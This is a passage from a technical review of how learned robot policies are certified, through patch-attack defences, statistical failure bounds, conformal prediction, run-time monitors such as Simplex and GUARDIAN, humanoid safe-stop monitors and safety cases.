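Results varied widely around these averages. Under patch attack, π0 succeeded in 82 percent of episodes in the suite that tests spatial relations, but only 36 percent were also certified. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 40 percent of the longest tasks when an object had an altered texture. Larger masks lowered success further because they hid more of the scene.

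The certified rates count the episodes that passed under the attacks in the experiment. They are not worst-case guarantees, because a different patch could make more checks fail. Nobody can tell in advance whether an episode will be certified, because the last decision may still fail.

The rate for OpenVLA-OFT is also surprisingly high, with at least 94 percent of episodes passing under patch attack. The threshold τ was set so that a clean episode passes with a probability of at least 50 percent, and conformal prediction then normally lets only slightly more than half of similar episodes pass. The threshold may have been high by chance, or the defended robot may have visited different states from those in the calibration episodes. The theorem holds in either case, but the pass rate is weak evidence of how the method would perform elsewhere.

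The evidence from real hardware is thin. Lu and colleagues ran a pick-and-place task ten times per condition, with π0.5 controlling one arm. The robot succeeded in 90 percent of trials without a patch, 40 percent with a patch, and 60 percent with both the patch and the defence. If the defence had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one between 40 and 60 percent would occur about two times in three. Only three of the ten defended trials were both successful and certified, a rate of 30 percent with an exact 95 percent confidence interval of 6.7 to 65.2 percent.

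### The cost of each decision

CertVLA needs many masked copies of an image, much as smoothing needs many noisy ones. With K masks, a certified decision takes at least K + 2 runs of the network: one on the unmasked image, one with the first mask, and K with a second mask added. It takes at most K² + K + 1 runs, when the algorithm has to try every first mask and all but the last fail, each at its final check. An 8 by 8 grid of masks, one of the settings that Lu and colleagues tested, therefore needs between 66 and 4,161 runs.

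At its normal speed, OpenVLA-OFT needs a new group of eight actions every 0.4 seconds. With 64 masks, each run would have to finish within 6 milliseconds in the best case and 0.1 milliseconds in the worst to keep that pace. Several processors could share the work. The arm could also wait between groups of actions, but if a person or another machine moved in the meantime, the certified action would be based on an outdated image.

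## Guarantees drawn from trials and calibration data

CertVLA limits how far a patch can change a robot's actions, but only experiments support the assumption that those actions complete the task. Anirudha Majumdar, Marco Pavone, Lars Lindemann and others derive the guarantee itself from experiments. They argue that engineers can't list every room, object and kind of lighting a robot will meet, but can sample them. If the sample is representative, a statistical theorem gives an upper bound on how often the robot will fail in new cases, even when the sample is small.

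These theorems treat the robot as a black box, so a policy with five billion parameters is no harder to certify this way than one with five thousand. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend one such method, conformal prediction, because it makes no assumptions about the learned model and is fast enough to run on a moving robot.

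### Counting failures

Suppose a policy fails in k of N independent trials, and the trials come from the same conditions as its future use. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the failure rate p that solves

P(at most k failures in N trials) = δ

Suppose a policy is tested in N independent trials. The upper bound on its failure rate is the rate p at which the probability of seeing no more failures than were observed equals δ. At any higher rate, that probability would be below δ. If there were no failures, the probability is (1 − p)ᴺ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/N). With 300 trials and δ = 0.05, p is 0.99 percent, so engineers can state with 95 percent confidence that the policy fails in less than about 1 percent of cases.

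Showing with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If each trial lasts a minute, a single robot would need 5.7 years of continuous testing. The bound also applies only to the policy tested, so the trials have to start over after a software update.

Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 samples to limit the error in a conformance rate to one percentage point with 99 percent confidence. If no trial fails, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate reaches 1 percent at the same confidence after only 459 trials. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it does not account for how much less results vary when failures are rare.

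GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, built an acceptance test around the Clopper-Pearson bound for buyers who can run a policy but not inspect it. They calculated how many trials would show, with 90 percent confidence, that a policy fails less than 5 percent of the time:

| Failures observed | Trials needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
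| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The test was tried on four policies in each of three simulated tasks, with 10,000 episodes per policy and noise setting. An episode counted as a failure if the robot did not complete the task or if it exceeded a safety budget. Both criteria matter because one walking policy failed its task in only 1.5 percent of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8 percent.

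Only two of the twelve policies passed without added noise. A third policy failed 4.6 percent of its episodes, which is below the limit, but its upper bound of 5.1 percent was above it. The researchers tested each policy under nine noise settings and wanted 90 percent confidence that all nine bounds held, so they divided the permitted 10 percent chance of error by nine. If they had tested only one setting, the bound would have been about 4.9 percent and the policy would have passed.

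The trials must also be independent, which is harder to arrange with a real robot than in a simulator. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, runs many jobs in a row without resetting the scene. Each job depends on the state left by earlier ones, so treating them as independent understates the uncertainty. For example, 300 jobs without failure might come from ten runs of 30. If the jobs in a run always succeeded or failed together, they would amount to ten trials, and the bound on the failure rate would be 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

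### Conformal prediction

Clopper-Pearson certifies a finished robot. Conformal prediction instead turns measured errors into an error limit that engineers can use in the design. They collect K calibration cases, calculate a score for each, such as the size of its error, and choose the permitted chance of error δ. The limit is then the pth smallest score, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

Suppose the wall robot makes 99 calibration runs, and engineers record the largest distance error in each one. If they allow a 5 percent chance that a new run's largest error exceeds the limit, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The 95th smallest of the 99 recorded errors becomes the limit, replacing the assumed 0.3 m. Because each recorded error is the largest in its run, the limit covers a whole run.

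The proof ranks the new run's score together with the 99 calibration scores. If all 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the limit only if it is among the five largest, which has a 5 percent probability. Independent runs from the same distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable runs need not be independent.

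The method needs at least 19 calibration runs for a 5 percent chance of error. With exactly 19, the limit is the largest score. With fewer, the rank p of the score that would set the limit is larger than the number of runs K, so no finite limit exists.

### Coverage on average and for one calibration set

The 95 percent guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. They usually collect one set and use it for every later run. If that set happens to contain unusually small errors, it produces a limit that is too low.

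The size of this effect can be calculated exactly if no two scores can tie. With 99 runs, the true coverage (the share of new runs that stay within the limit) varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. It falls below 95 percent for about 44 percent of sets and below 90 percent for about 2.5 percent. To be 99 percent sure that their set gives at least 95 percent coverage, engineers would have to set the limit at the largest of the 99 scores.

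The weaker, averaged guarantee takes less data. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tuned systems that warn a driver of an imminent collision or predict that a robot will drop an object. They wanted each system to miss at most 5 percent of dangerous situations, but had only about 30 examples of danger. Even if a system detected all 30, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its miss rate would be 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. With conformal prediction, 30 examples are enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5 percent, averaged over calibration sets. In many of their experiments, the tuned systems also gave false alarms in less than 1 percent of safe situations.

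### Bounds for policies trained on the same environments

Both methods need data that was not used in training, because a policy trained in certain rooms will probably do better there than elsewhere. PAC-Bayes bounds remove this requirement by adding a penalty for how much the policy learned from the data.

Before seeing the N training environments, engineers choose a probability distribution P over possible policies, called the prior. Training produces a second distribution Q, and the robot draws its policy from Q at the start of each episode. One standard version of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

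new failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N))

KL(Q‖P) measures how far training moved Q from the prior P. Suppose the policy fails in 5 percent of 1,000 training environments, and δ is 0.01. The bound on the failure rate in new environments is then 14.7 percent if KL is 10, and 28.3 percent if KL is 100. The bound is therefore useful only when the prior already favours policies close to the final ones.

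Majumdar and colleagues have used PAC-Bayes theory to bound the performance of robot policies in new environments. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, argues that such methods require end-to-end training and a good prior, so they do not suit a perception network that someone else has already trained.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use samples to keep a policy that is still learning close to its safety limit, such as a maximum probability of collision per episode. Their theorem bounds any violation by the bias of the estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks with more trial runs. However, the required number of runs grows with the number of parameters. With 10,000 parameters, gradient estimates whose components lie between −1 and 1, and a sampling error of 0.1,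 the formula requires about 30 million runs per update for 99 percent confidence. The method produced working controllers for a humanoid and a small drone, but the researchers acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

### Perceive with Confidence

Dixit and colleagues certified a four-legged robot that walks through rooms full of chairs. A pretrained network, 3DETR, draws a three-dimensional box around each obstacle it detects, and a planner keeps the robot out of the boxes. If a box is too small or in the wrong place, the robot may walk into a chair. Their method, PwC, enlarges every box by an amount calculated with conformal prediction.

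Enlarging the boxes changes what the robot sees, much as a new controller does. With larger boxes, the planner chooses different paths, and the robot sees the chairs from different angles and distances. Errors recorded along the old paths are then no longer exchangeable with errors along the new ones.

Dixit and colleagues avoid this by calibrating for every position at once. The score for a room is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes contain all visible obstacles, whatever the robot's position in the room. Since this score does not depend on the robot's path, the guarantee holds for any planner. In practice, they checked 2,000 fixed positions per room, so the proof strictly covers only those positions.

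The calibration set was 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m by 8 m with one to five chairs, and the allowed chance of error was 15 percent per room. The ordinary conformal rule would use the 341st smallest score. Requiring 99 percent confidence that this particular set of rooms was good enough to meet the error limit raises that to about the 357th. Every box was then enlarged by about 0.75 m on each side.

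Boxes that large would block many rooms completely, but the blocked space shrinks as the robot moves. If the boxes contain every visible chair from every position, a chair must lie where the boxes from all the robot's views so far overlap. The robot can treat the rest of the space it has seen as free. The planner stays within this free space and avoids any state from which the robot could no longer stop in time. Together, these steps limit the chance of a collision in a new room to 15 percent.

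For comparison, the researchers calibrated the same detector on its average performance across positions, which gave an enlargement of only 0.05 m. They ran both versions in 100 new simulated rooms with two planner settings, one of which weighted the remaining distance ten times as heavily as the other. An obstacle counts as missed if the calculated free space overlapped a chair at any point.

| Calibration | Planner setting | Rooms with a missed obstacle | Rooms with a collision |
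|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | Standard | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | Greater weight on distance to goal | 64% | 2% |
| Every position (PwC) | Standard | 0% | 0% |
| Every position (PwC) | Greater weight on distance to goal | 2% | 0% |

With averaged calibration, the detector missed an obstacle in far more than the permitted 15 percent of rooms under both settings. The low number of collisions under one setting was therefore not evidence that the detector was reliable.

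PwC reached the goal slightly less often than the methods without its guarantee. Training the detector further on some of the calibration rooms narrowed this gap, but left fewer rooms for calibration. With 200 rooms for training and 200 for calibration, the enlargement was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94 percent of rooms. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the enlargement grew to 0.93 m and success fell to 76 percent. When there are fewer calibration rooms, the enlargement must be sufficient in a larger share of them to give the same guarantee, about 94 of 100 rooms compared with about 270 of 300 (90 percent).

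The team then tested a real Unitree Go1 robot in 30 chair arrangements it had not seen, using the calibration from simulation. With PwC, the robot avoided collisions in 27 of the 30. With averaged calibration, it missed an obstacle in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. Paths were about as long with PwC as with averaged calibration, even though some gaps between chairs were only 1.8 m wide, which left about 0.4 m between the enlarged boxes.

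The difference between the two versions is too large to be due to chance. The evidence that the real robot meets the 15 percent limit is weaker, because three failures in 30 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 24 percent at 95 percent confidence. The theorem did not strictly apply to the real trials, because the real rooms held four to eight chairs and the simulated rooms held at most five. The method also assumes that obstacles do not move.

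### Stopping a comparison early

Many robotics papers report 20 to 40 real trials per policy, too few for most comparisons. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 trials of each policy. In an example from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), two policies differ by 18 percentage points after 20 trials each, yet the chance that the apparently worse policy is better is still more than one in ten.

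Testers could save trials by stopping as soon as the result is clear, but this makes an ordinary significance test unreliable. If they check after every trial and stop at the first significant result, they will find false differences far more often than the stated 5 percent.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use a test based on betting instead. The tester starts with 1 unit of money and repeatedly bets that the new policy is better than the old one. After each pair of trials, the amount changes from Xₙ to

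Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ(1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the share of the money at stake. The test adjusts ξ after each pair, based on the results so far and before the next pair of scores is known. If the new policy is no better, the money does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The tester can therefore check the total after every trial and stop once it reaches 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, this could happen after eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeded, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

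One paper replayed data from an earlier study that compared two robot policies on five real tasks over 500 trials. The paper's new test needed 388 trials when each one counted only as a success or a failure, and 286 when the robot got partial credit for completing some of the steps. An older betting method needed 260 with partial credit, so the savings on these tasks came from stopping early and scoring more finely, not from the new method.

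The test still requires independent trials, and it only ranks policies, so the better of two may still be unsafe. Scores that give partial credit for progress may not reflect safety at all.

### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but their success rate can differ from the real one. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running some trials in both worlds, with the same object in the same position:

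estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

For example, if a policy scores 80 percent in simulation and its real score is 10 points lower in the paired trials, its estimated real score is 70 percent. The confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in both the average simulation score and the average difference.

One study took a policy trained to pick up a tomato and tested it on 60 household objects, with five real trials per object. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90 percent confidence interval from 18.7 to 16.0 percentage points. Matching this with real trials alone would have required over 25 percent more objects. The savings depend on how well simulation predicts individual results. For the policy π0, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59 across four starting positions, and the method saved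 about 20 percent of real trials. Without the hardest position, the correlation dropped to about zero and the method saved no trials.

The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) needs no paired trials. It uses simulators only to decide how to bet on the next real result, and only real results change the bettor's money. A bad simulator therefore leads to bad bets and a wider interval, but the interval still contains the true average with the stated probability. Across synthetic data and tests on a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a mobile arm, the intervals were on average 52 percent narrower than those of competing methods with valid guarantees. The advantage fell to 32 percent with at most 30 real results and to 10 percent with at most ten.

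These methods are much better at estimating average performance than at ruling out rare accidents. If a robot crashes once in 10,000 real trials and never in simulation, a few hundred paired trials will probably show no difference between the two.

### An average rate and a single episode

A low average failure rate can hide a dangerous situation. Suppose a delivery robot loses control on half of its trips down a steep ramp and never fails anywhere else. If 2 percent of its trips include the ramp, its overall failure rate is 1 percent, which greatly understates the risk to someone standing at the bottom of the ramp.

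Engineers can respond by calibrating separately for each kind of situation, as Luo and colleagues did for their warning systems. They guaranteed that a minimum share of dangerous situations would trigger a warning, because a system that never warned would still be right most of the time if danger were rare. But each category needs its own data, at least 19 cases for a 5 percent chance of error, and someone has to think of the category in advance. Engineers also cannot narrow a category to a single episode, because there would be no earlier cases to calibrate on.

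Failures may also occur together. Luo and colleagues point out that their guarantee limits the chance of failure in each dangerous situation but allows one failure to make another more likely. This matters little to a driver who may face one collision in a lifetime, but it matters more to the owner of a large fleet, because many vehicles could fail at once. Luo and colleagues found little correlation between failures in two real driving datasets, but this finding is not part of the guarantee.

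### When conditions change

A statistical bound no longer applies when the robot's conditions differ from those of the trials. In tests by GS and colleagues, one navigation policy failed in 2.9 percent of episodes with perfect sensors, within its certified bound of 3.3 percent. When the researchers added random sensor noise scaled to 5 percent of each reading's range, the policy failed in 38.9 percent of episodes, a weakness that ten thousand trials without noise had not revealed.

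Supporters of statistical guarantees reply that every certificate depends on assumptions, and that engineers can test the changes they expect. GS and colleagues calculate a separate bound for each combination of sensor and motor noise, then certify the policy only for the combinations that pass. The navigation policy passed with motor noise of up to 10 percent. PwC also accounts in advance for the shift that the robot's own movements cause.

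Neither approach covers a change that nobody included. A deliberate attack also breaks exchangeability, because the attacker chooses the new case. The navigation policy's failure rate stayed at 2.9 percent under one simulated attack on its sensors, but that result does not bound the harm from a better attack. Even for natural noise, the certificate is useful only if someone measures the noise on the real robot and checks that it is within the certified range.

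## Guarding an uncertified policy at run time

A certificate based on trials no longer holds when conditions leave the tested range or when engineers update the policy. Run-time assurance avoids this problem by adding a small component that sits between the learned policy and the motors and can overrule the policy. Engineers leave the policy itself unproved and prove that, with this component in place, the robot stays safe whatever the policy commands.

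The main argument for this approach is that proof takes a lot of work. *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues, 2020) cites seL4, an operating system core with about 10,000 lines of code, which took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years to verify. Such methods are feasible for a monitor with a few hundred lines of code, but far from feasible for a policy with five billion parameters. Aircraft engineers already use a similar arrangement. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a simpler second one, derived from the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

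### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and others developed the standard design, Simplex, in the 1990s. It combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted fallback that is simple enough to prove safe, and a monitor that switches between them. In a learned robot system, the policy is the untrusted controller.

Engineers first work out the recovery region R, the set of states from which the fallback can always keep the robot safe. R is smaller than the set of safe states. A robot moving at full speed 10 cm from a wall has not crashed yet, but no fallback can save it. At each check, the monitor calculates every state that the policy's command could lead to before the next check. Islam, Murthy and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use barrier functions to find R and reachability analysis to look one decision period ahead. The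 switching rule is:

- u = π(x), if Reach(x, π(x), Δ) lies entirely inside R
- u = π_F(x), otherwise

Here π is the learned policy, π_F is the fallback and Δ is the time between checks. If the monitor accepts a command, the robot will still be in R at the next check. If it rejects the command, the fallback can keep the robot safe because the robot is in R now. This reasoning does not depend on how π chooses its commands.

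The robot in front of the wall needs 1.2 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the robot can cover 0.2 m between checks, so the monitor lets the policy continue at 2 m/s only while the wall is at least 1.4 m away. Engineers can retrain the policy without repeating this calculation, which depends only on the robot's top speed, delay and brakes.

Shields and safety filters are related designs. A shield usually guards a policy that chooses from a finite list of actions, and it blocks any action after which failure could become unavoidable. A safety filter passes an action if it is provably safe and otherwise replaces it. Some filters use the value V(x) from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which is zero or positive at any state x where some series of commands can keep the robot safe against every allowed disturbance. These filters pass a command if V cannot fall below zero as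 a result. Filters that use control barrier functions usually adjust the command gradually as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set.

### When to hand over

A monitor that overrides the policy too early sacrifices performance, while one that overrides it too late may leave the robot in a state from which the fallback cannot recover. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) object that filters steer robots away from their physical limits, where a racing car performs best. They leave the policy's commands unchanged until a single planned switch to a recovery mode, and they certify only that mode.

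Their certificate is a tube of states around the recovery mode's path. If the robot switches at time τ from anywhere in the tube, its distance L from the path, measured with suitable weights, shrinks exponentially:

L(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t−τ)) L(τ)

At the edge of a tube of radius r, the recovery mode reduces L at a rate of at least γr. The robot therefore stays in the tube as long as disturbances and model errors increase L no faster than that.

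Berrueta and colleagues tested the method on a full-size driverless racing car in the rain, at up to 20 m/s. The car followed an aggressive racing line, with a more cautious line as its recovery path. Its planners forecast the next five seconds under each mode about ten times a second. The car switched to the recovery mode eight times in 30 minutes. In one case, the software scheduled the switch 0.93 s before the forecast crossed the safety threshold. A combined measure of sideways error and drift was between 0.25 and 0.80 before each switch and below 0.09 afterward.

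Eight successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31 percent at 95 percent confidence. The method needs no proof about the aggressive mode, but it needs a forecast of where that mode will take the car, and such forecasts are least reliable on a wet track. Berrueta and colleagues have no certified rule for returning to the aggressive mode afterwards.

Computing a new control law also takes time. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) describes how to convert a safety certificate in advance into a time limit for the current control law. A scheduler then only has to track the time while the robot moves. If a new control law arrives late or fails its check, the robot falls back.

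Conformal prediction can set such a deadline from data. Suppose engineers simulate 99 failures and record, for each one, how long after the first alarm the fallback could still have saved the robot. If a new failure is exchangeable with these, it has a 95 percent chance of leaving at least as much time as the fifth-shortest recorded time. If that time is 0.8 s, the handover must happen within 0.8 s of the first alarm.

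People make the timing harder, because a cautious filter has to allow for everything they might do. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) studied a simulated car approaching someone crossing the road. At first, the car can't tell whether the person is walking or riding a Segway, or which of nine points they are heading for. Hu's filter tracks the robot's belief, meaning the probability of each possibility. Once a possibility becomes unlikely enough, the filter stops allowing for movements that only that possibility would explain.

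In 1,000 simulated encounters with a person controlled by a policy trained to cause accidents, the car stayed safe 94.3 percent of the time. With a filter that ignored beliefs, it stayed safe 77.7 percent of the time and completed its task far less often.

The belief filter has 18 state variables, too many to calculate V exactly, so Hu approximated V with a neural network. Because of this approximation, the filter needs its own certificate. In 20,000 simulated encounters lasting up to ten seconds, the car failed 438 times, which certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34 percent with 99.999 percent confidence. In 338 of the failures, the car had wrongly ruled out what the person did. Hu therefore trained another network to predict such mistakes and excluded the starting states where it predicted one, about 4.7 percent of the total. In 20,000 encounters from the remaining states, the car failed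 107 times, and the certified rate rose to 99.21 percent.

The higher rate does not cover the excluded states, where the car must use a more cautious filter or hand control to its driver. Drivers may not be ready to take over, since people who only supervise a car tend to become less alert, a problem Chow and colleagues also raise. Hu's guarantee applies only to encounters like the simulated ones, with one fixed opponent, and assumes the filter's actions do not change the distribution of encounters.

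### A monitor that shares the policy's cameras

Critics object that a monitor is only as reliable as the state estimate it receives. If a perception network fails to detect a pedestrian, the policy will drive on and the monitor won't intervene, because both use the same estimate, which shows an empty road.

One reply is to give the monitor its own sensors, but this works well only if they fail for different reasons than the policy's sensors. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss one obstacle in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, such as fog, both miss about one in 10,000. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 10 percent share as a cautious assumption for redundant safety hardware.

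Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) extended Simplex to cover some physical failures. Their version, RSimplex, adds an uncertainty monitor and a more robust fallback. Either the monitor or the usual state check can trigger a switch to the fallback.

Chow and colleagues argue that giving a monitor its own, simpler perception will not work for driverless cars. They want a monitor to be verifiable, honest (it intervenes only when there is danger) and sound (it prevents accidents in a wide range of normal conditions). Being both honest and sound requires sophisticated perception. A simpler monitor, such as automatic emergency braking, may start braking too late to prevent a collision. One that uses the car's full perception system can do better, but that system is too complex to verify.

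### Certified control

Chow and colleagues' solution, certified control, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For each action, the main controller must give the monitor selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe, and the monitor checks that evidence. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so a faulty or hacked controller can choose which readings to submit but can't alter or invent any.

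For example, a lidar point shows that nothing blocked the light between the sensor and the surface that reflected it. If enough points cover the lane beyond the car's stopping distance, the lane contains no large obstacle. The monitor checks that the points span the lane and that no horizontal gap between them is too wide.

The division of work is useful in snow, for example, because the monitor does not have to repeat the controller's complicated task of deciding which points are snowflakes and leaving them out. If the controller mistakes a real obstacle for snow, leaving out its points creates a gap, and the monitor rejects the action. In tests on a one-tenth-scale car, the monitor approved driving through paper confetti, which stood in for snow. It stopped the car when the controller wrongly filtered out plastic cables that represented fallen branches.

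The lidar monitor has 82 lines of code, while the part of the controller that prepares the evidence has 2,231, including libraries. But the monitor can miss obstacles small enough to fit within the permitted gap. With one setting, it rules out obstacles at least 90 cm wide at a distance of 96 m, which is enough to detect a car but not a motorcycle.

Camera evidence is weaker. To check lane markings, the monitor tests whether the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the signed image. It caught several errors in recorded drives, but it also rejected lines that were faded or hidden behind other cars. Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane marking, so a further check uses lidar to confirm that the lines lie on the ground. The monitor has to accept the controller's estimate of where the ground is.

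Signatures do not protect against attacks on the scene. An attacker can paint a false lane line or send false light pulses, and the sensor will still sign the resulting data. *Planning to Stop* (2026) applies the same split between proposing and checking to robots that must stop at a goal, with an emergency brake as the fallback.

### GUARDIAN

A filter can also allow for the possibility that an attacker has altered the image. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, assume that the attacker can change every pixel by at most ε. Their filter, GUARDIAN, works as follows at each step:

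1. Form the set of all images within ε of the one received. The unaltered image must be among them.
2. Use a network verifier, such as CROWN, to bound every state estimate that the perception module could produce from these images.
3. Widen the bounds by the module's largest error on unaltered images. The resulting set X must contain the true state.
4. Pass the policy's command if it is safe for every state in X. Otherwise, send the command with the best worst-case outcome.

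The last step uses the formula

Φ(X, u) = min V(f(s, u, d)), over all states s in X and all allowed disturbances d

where f gives the next state. GUARDIAN passes u if Φ(X, u) is at least zero, and otherwise sends the command u* that makes Φ as large as possible.

Let Ω be the set of states where V is at least zero. Rober and colleagues prove by induction that a robot that starts in Ω never leaves it. Suppose the true state is in Ω at some step. If GUARDIAN sends a command whose Φ is at least zero, that command leads to a state in Ω from every state in X, including the true one.

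The case is harder when X is so wide that no command is safe for every state in it. The proof then assumes that moving the control further in one direction, such as steering further right, never makes the outcome worse for any state in X near the edge of Ω. The assumption isn't necessary for states further inside, because no single command can take the robot out of Ω from there. Since the true state is in Ω, some command would keep it there, although the filter can't identify which one. GUARDIAN steers as far as possible in the assumed direction, at least as far as that command would, so the next state is also in Ω.

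Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on the taxiing aircraft from earlier sections, with images of 8 by 16 pixels and three state variables. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.021, the aircraft left the runway without GUARDIAN but stayed on it with GUARDIAN from the same starting point. Each step took about 0.032 s on a desktop computer, well within the 0.1 s between commands. For about 3 m, X extended beyond the safe set, and the filter steered as far right as it could, as in the harder case of the proof.

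The researchers then sampled 100,000 paths that the aircraft could have taken, given the images and the filter's commands. All of the paths stayed on the runway, but they came from a single attacked run, so they are much weaker evidence than 100,000 separate attacks would be.

In another simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. Under attack, an ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter did not keep the vehicle inside the safe area, but GUARDIAN did in every run shown. GUARDIAN also became more cautious where the arrangement of landmarks made the position estimate easier to disturb. In a system with one state variable, measurement-robust barrier functions were more conservative than GUARDIAN, and they sometimes failed to find an acceptable command when ε rose from 0.1 to 0.2.

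GUARDIAN answers the objection about shared cameras only for changes of at most ε per pixel, and a printed patch can change pixels by much more. The filter also relies on a calibrated bound on the perception error for unaltered images, so the proof would not hold if natural error exceeded that bound, even without an attack.

The proof covers only one control input. The landmark vehicle had two, but its control problem could be split into two separate problems. The computation needed to calculate V grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The theorem applies only while X is small enough for the argument about a common safe direction to hold, so the robot must check this as it runs.

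### Robots that cannot simply stop

All these designs need a fallback that works. For a factory arm or a wheeled robot, the fallback can be as simple as cutting the power and letting the machine come to rest. Ding and colleagues at Siemens point out that cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, which can injure someone. The humanoid's safe state is standing still, which requires a working balance controller.

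One work cell built for a Unitree G1 humanoid measures 3 by 1.5 m and has a light curtain across its open side. The curtain is a set of light beams that detects anyone entering, and it is independent of the robot's cameras. When something interrupts the beams, a safety-rated computer sends the robot a stop command by radio.

In a similar Siemens system for ordinary machines, the parts that detect the danger and decide to stop have about six dangerous failures per billion hours. A pair of switches then cuts the power. The G1 has to use its own balance controller instead, which is uncertified and runs alongside the stop-command software on a computer without a safety rating. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no safety rating for the complete chain.

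An emergency stop can come at any moment, so a humanoid should always be in a state from which it can stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define a state's stoppability as a probability:

V_stop(x) = P(the fallback reaches a stable standing pose without a fall, forbidden collision or other failure, starting from x)

They trained a neural network to estimate this probability and trigger the stop when the estimate falls below a threshold α. They trained it on simulated stops that started from states the robot passes through during its task. Most of these stops succeed, so the researchers took extra samples where the network's predictions were poor, typically near the boundary between stoppable and unstoppable states. They also ran the monitor on a real G1.

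Unlike a Simplex monitor, this network is itself learned and has not been proven correct. If it rates a state as safe when the robot cannot stop safely from it, the robot may fall when someone presses the emergency stop. Its estimates also apply only to one fallback in a known task and environment. ISO 25785-1, an international safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots, was still a committee draft in June 2026.

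## Safety cases and standards: certification from combined evidence

The Siemens engineers could estimate a failure rate for the parts of their system that decide to stop, but not for the humanoid's balance controller. Safety engineers find similar gaps in almost every machine. They argue that no single theorem can certify a robot, because its safety also depends on worn brake pads, wet floors and people who prop gates open. They say the developer should instead present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

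A proof or a statistical bound can be evidence for one claim in a safety case. The developer then has to turn each assumption behind the proof or bound, such as that the brakes work, into a further claim and support it with tests, design measures or monitoring.

### A safety case for the stopping robot

The robot driving toward a wall at 2 m/s needs 1.2 m to stop and brakes when it estimates that the wall is 1.5 m away. The top claim of its safety case could be that it does not hit a wall or rack while working in one particular hall. That claim follows from three sub-claims.

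| Sub-claim | Evidence | What keeps it true |
|---|---|---|
| The distance estimate is never more than 0.3 m too long | 459 independent approaches in the hall, none with a larger error | Log of every approach |
| The brakes act within 0.1 s, and speed stays at or below 2 m/s | Worst-case timing analysis; test of the speed limiter | Hardware timer that brakes if a camera frame is late |
| The brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² | Tests with full load on the most slippery permitted floor | Monthly inspection; no driving on wet floors |

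The evidence does not fully support the first sub-claim as worded. The 459 approaches show, with 99 percent confidence, only that fewer than 1 percent of approaches exceed the error limit. At 200 approaches a day, that still allows almost two excessive errors a day. Few of these errors would cause a collision, because the brakes usually perform better than the worst permitted value and the delay is usually shorter. But the developer still has to either weaken the top claim to match the evidence or find more evidence.

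A reviewer might object that all 459 approaches were to painted walls and that the owner is about to install a glass partition. A camera may look through the glass and estimate the distance to the wall behind it. Safety engineers call this kind of objection a defeater. The developer could ban glass from the hall or add an ultrasonic sensor, since glass reflects sound. If the sensor is accurate to 0.1 m and triggers the brakes at a reading of 1.3 m, the robot is at least 1.2 m from the glass when the brakes are triggered.

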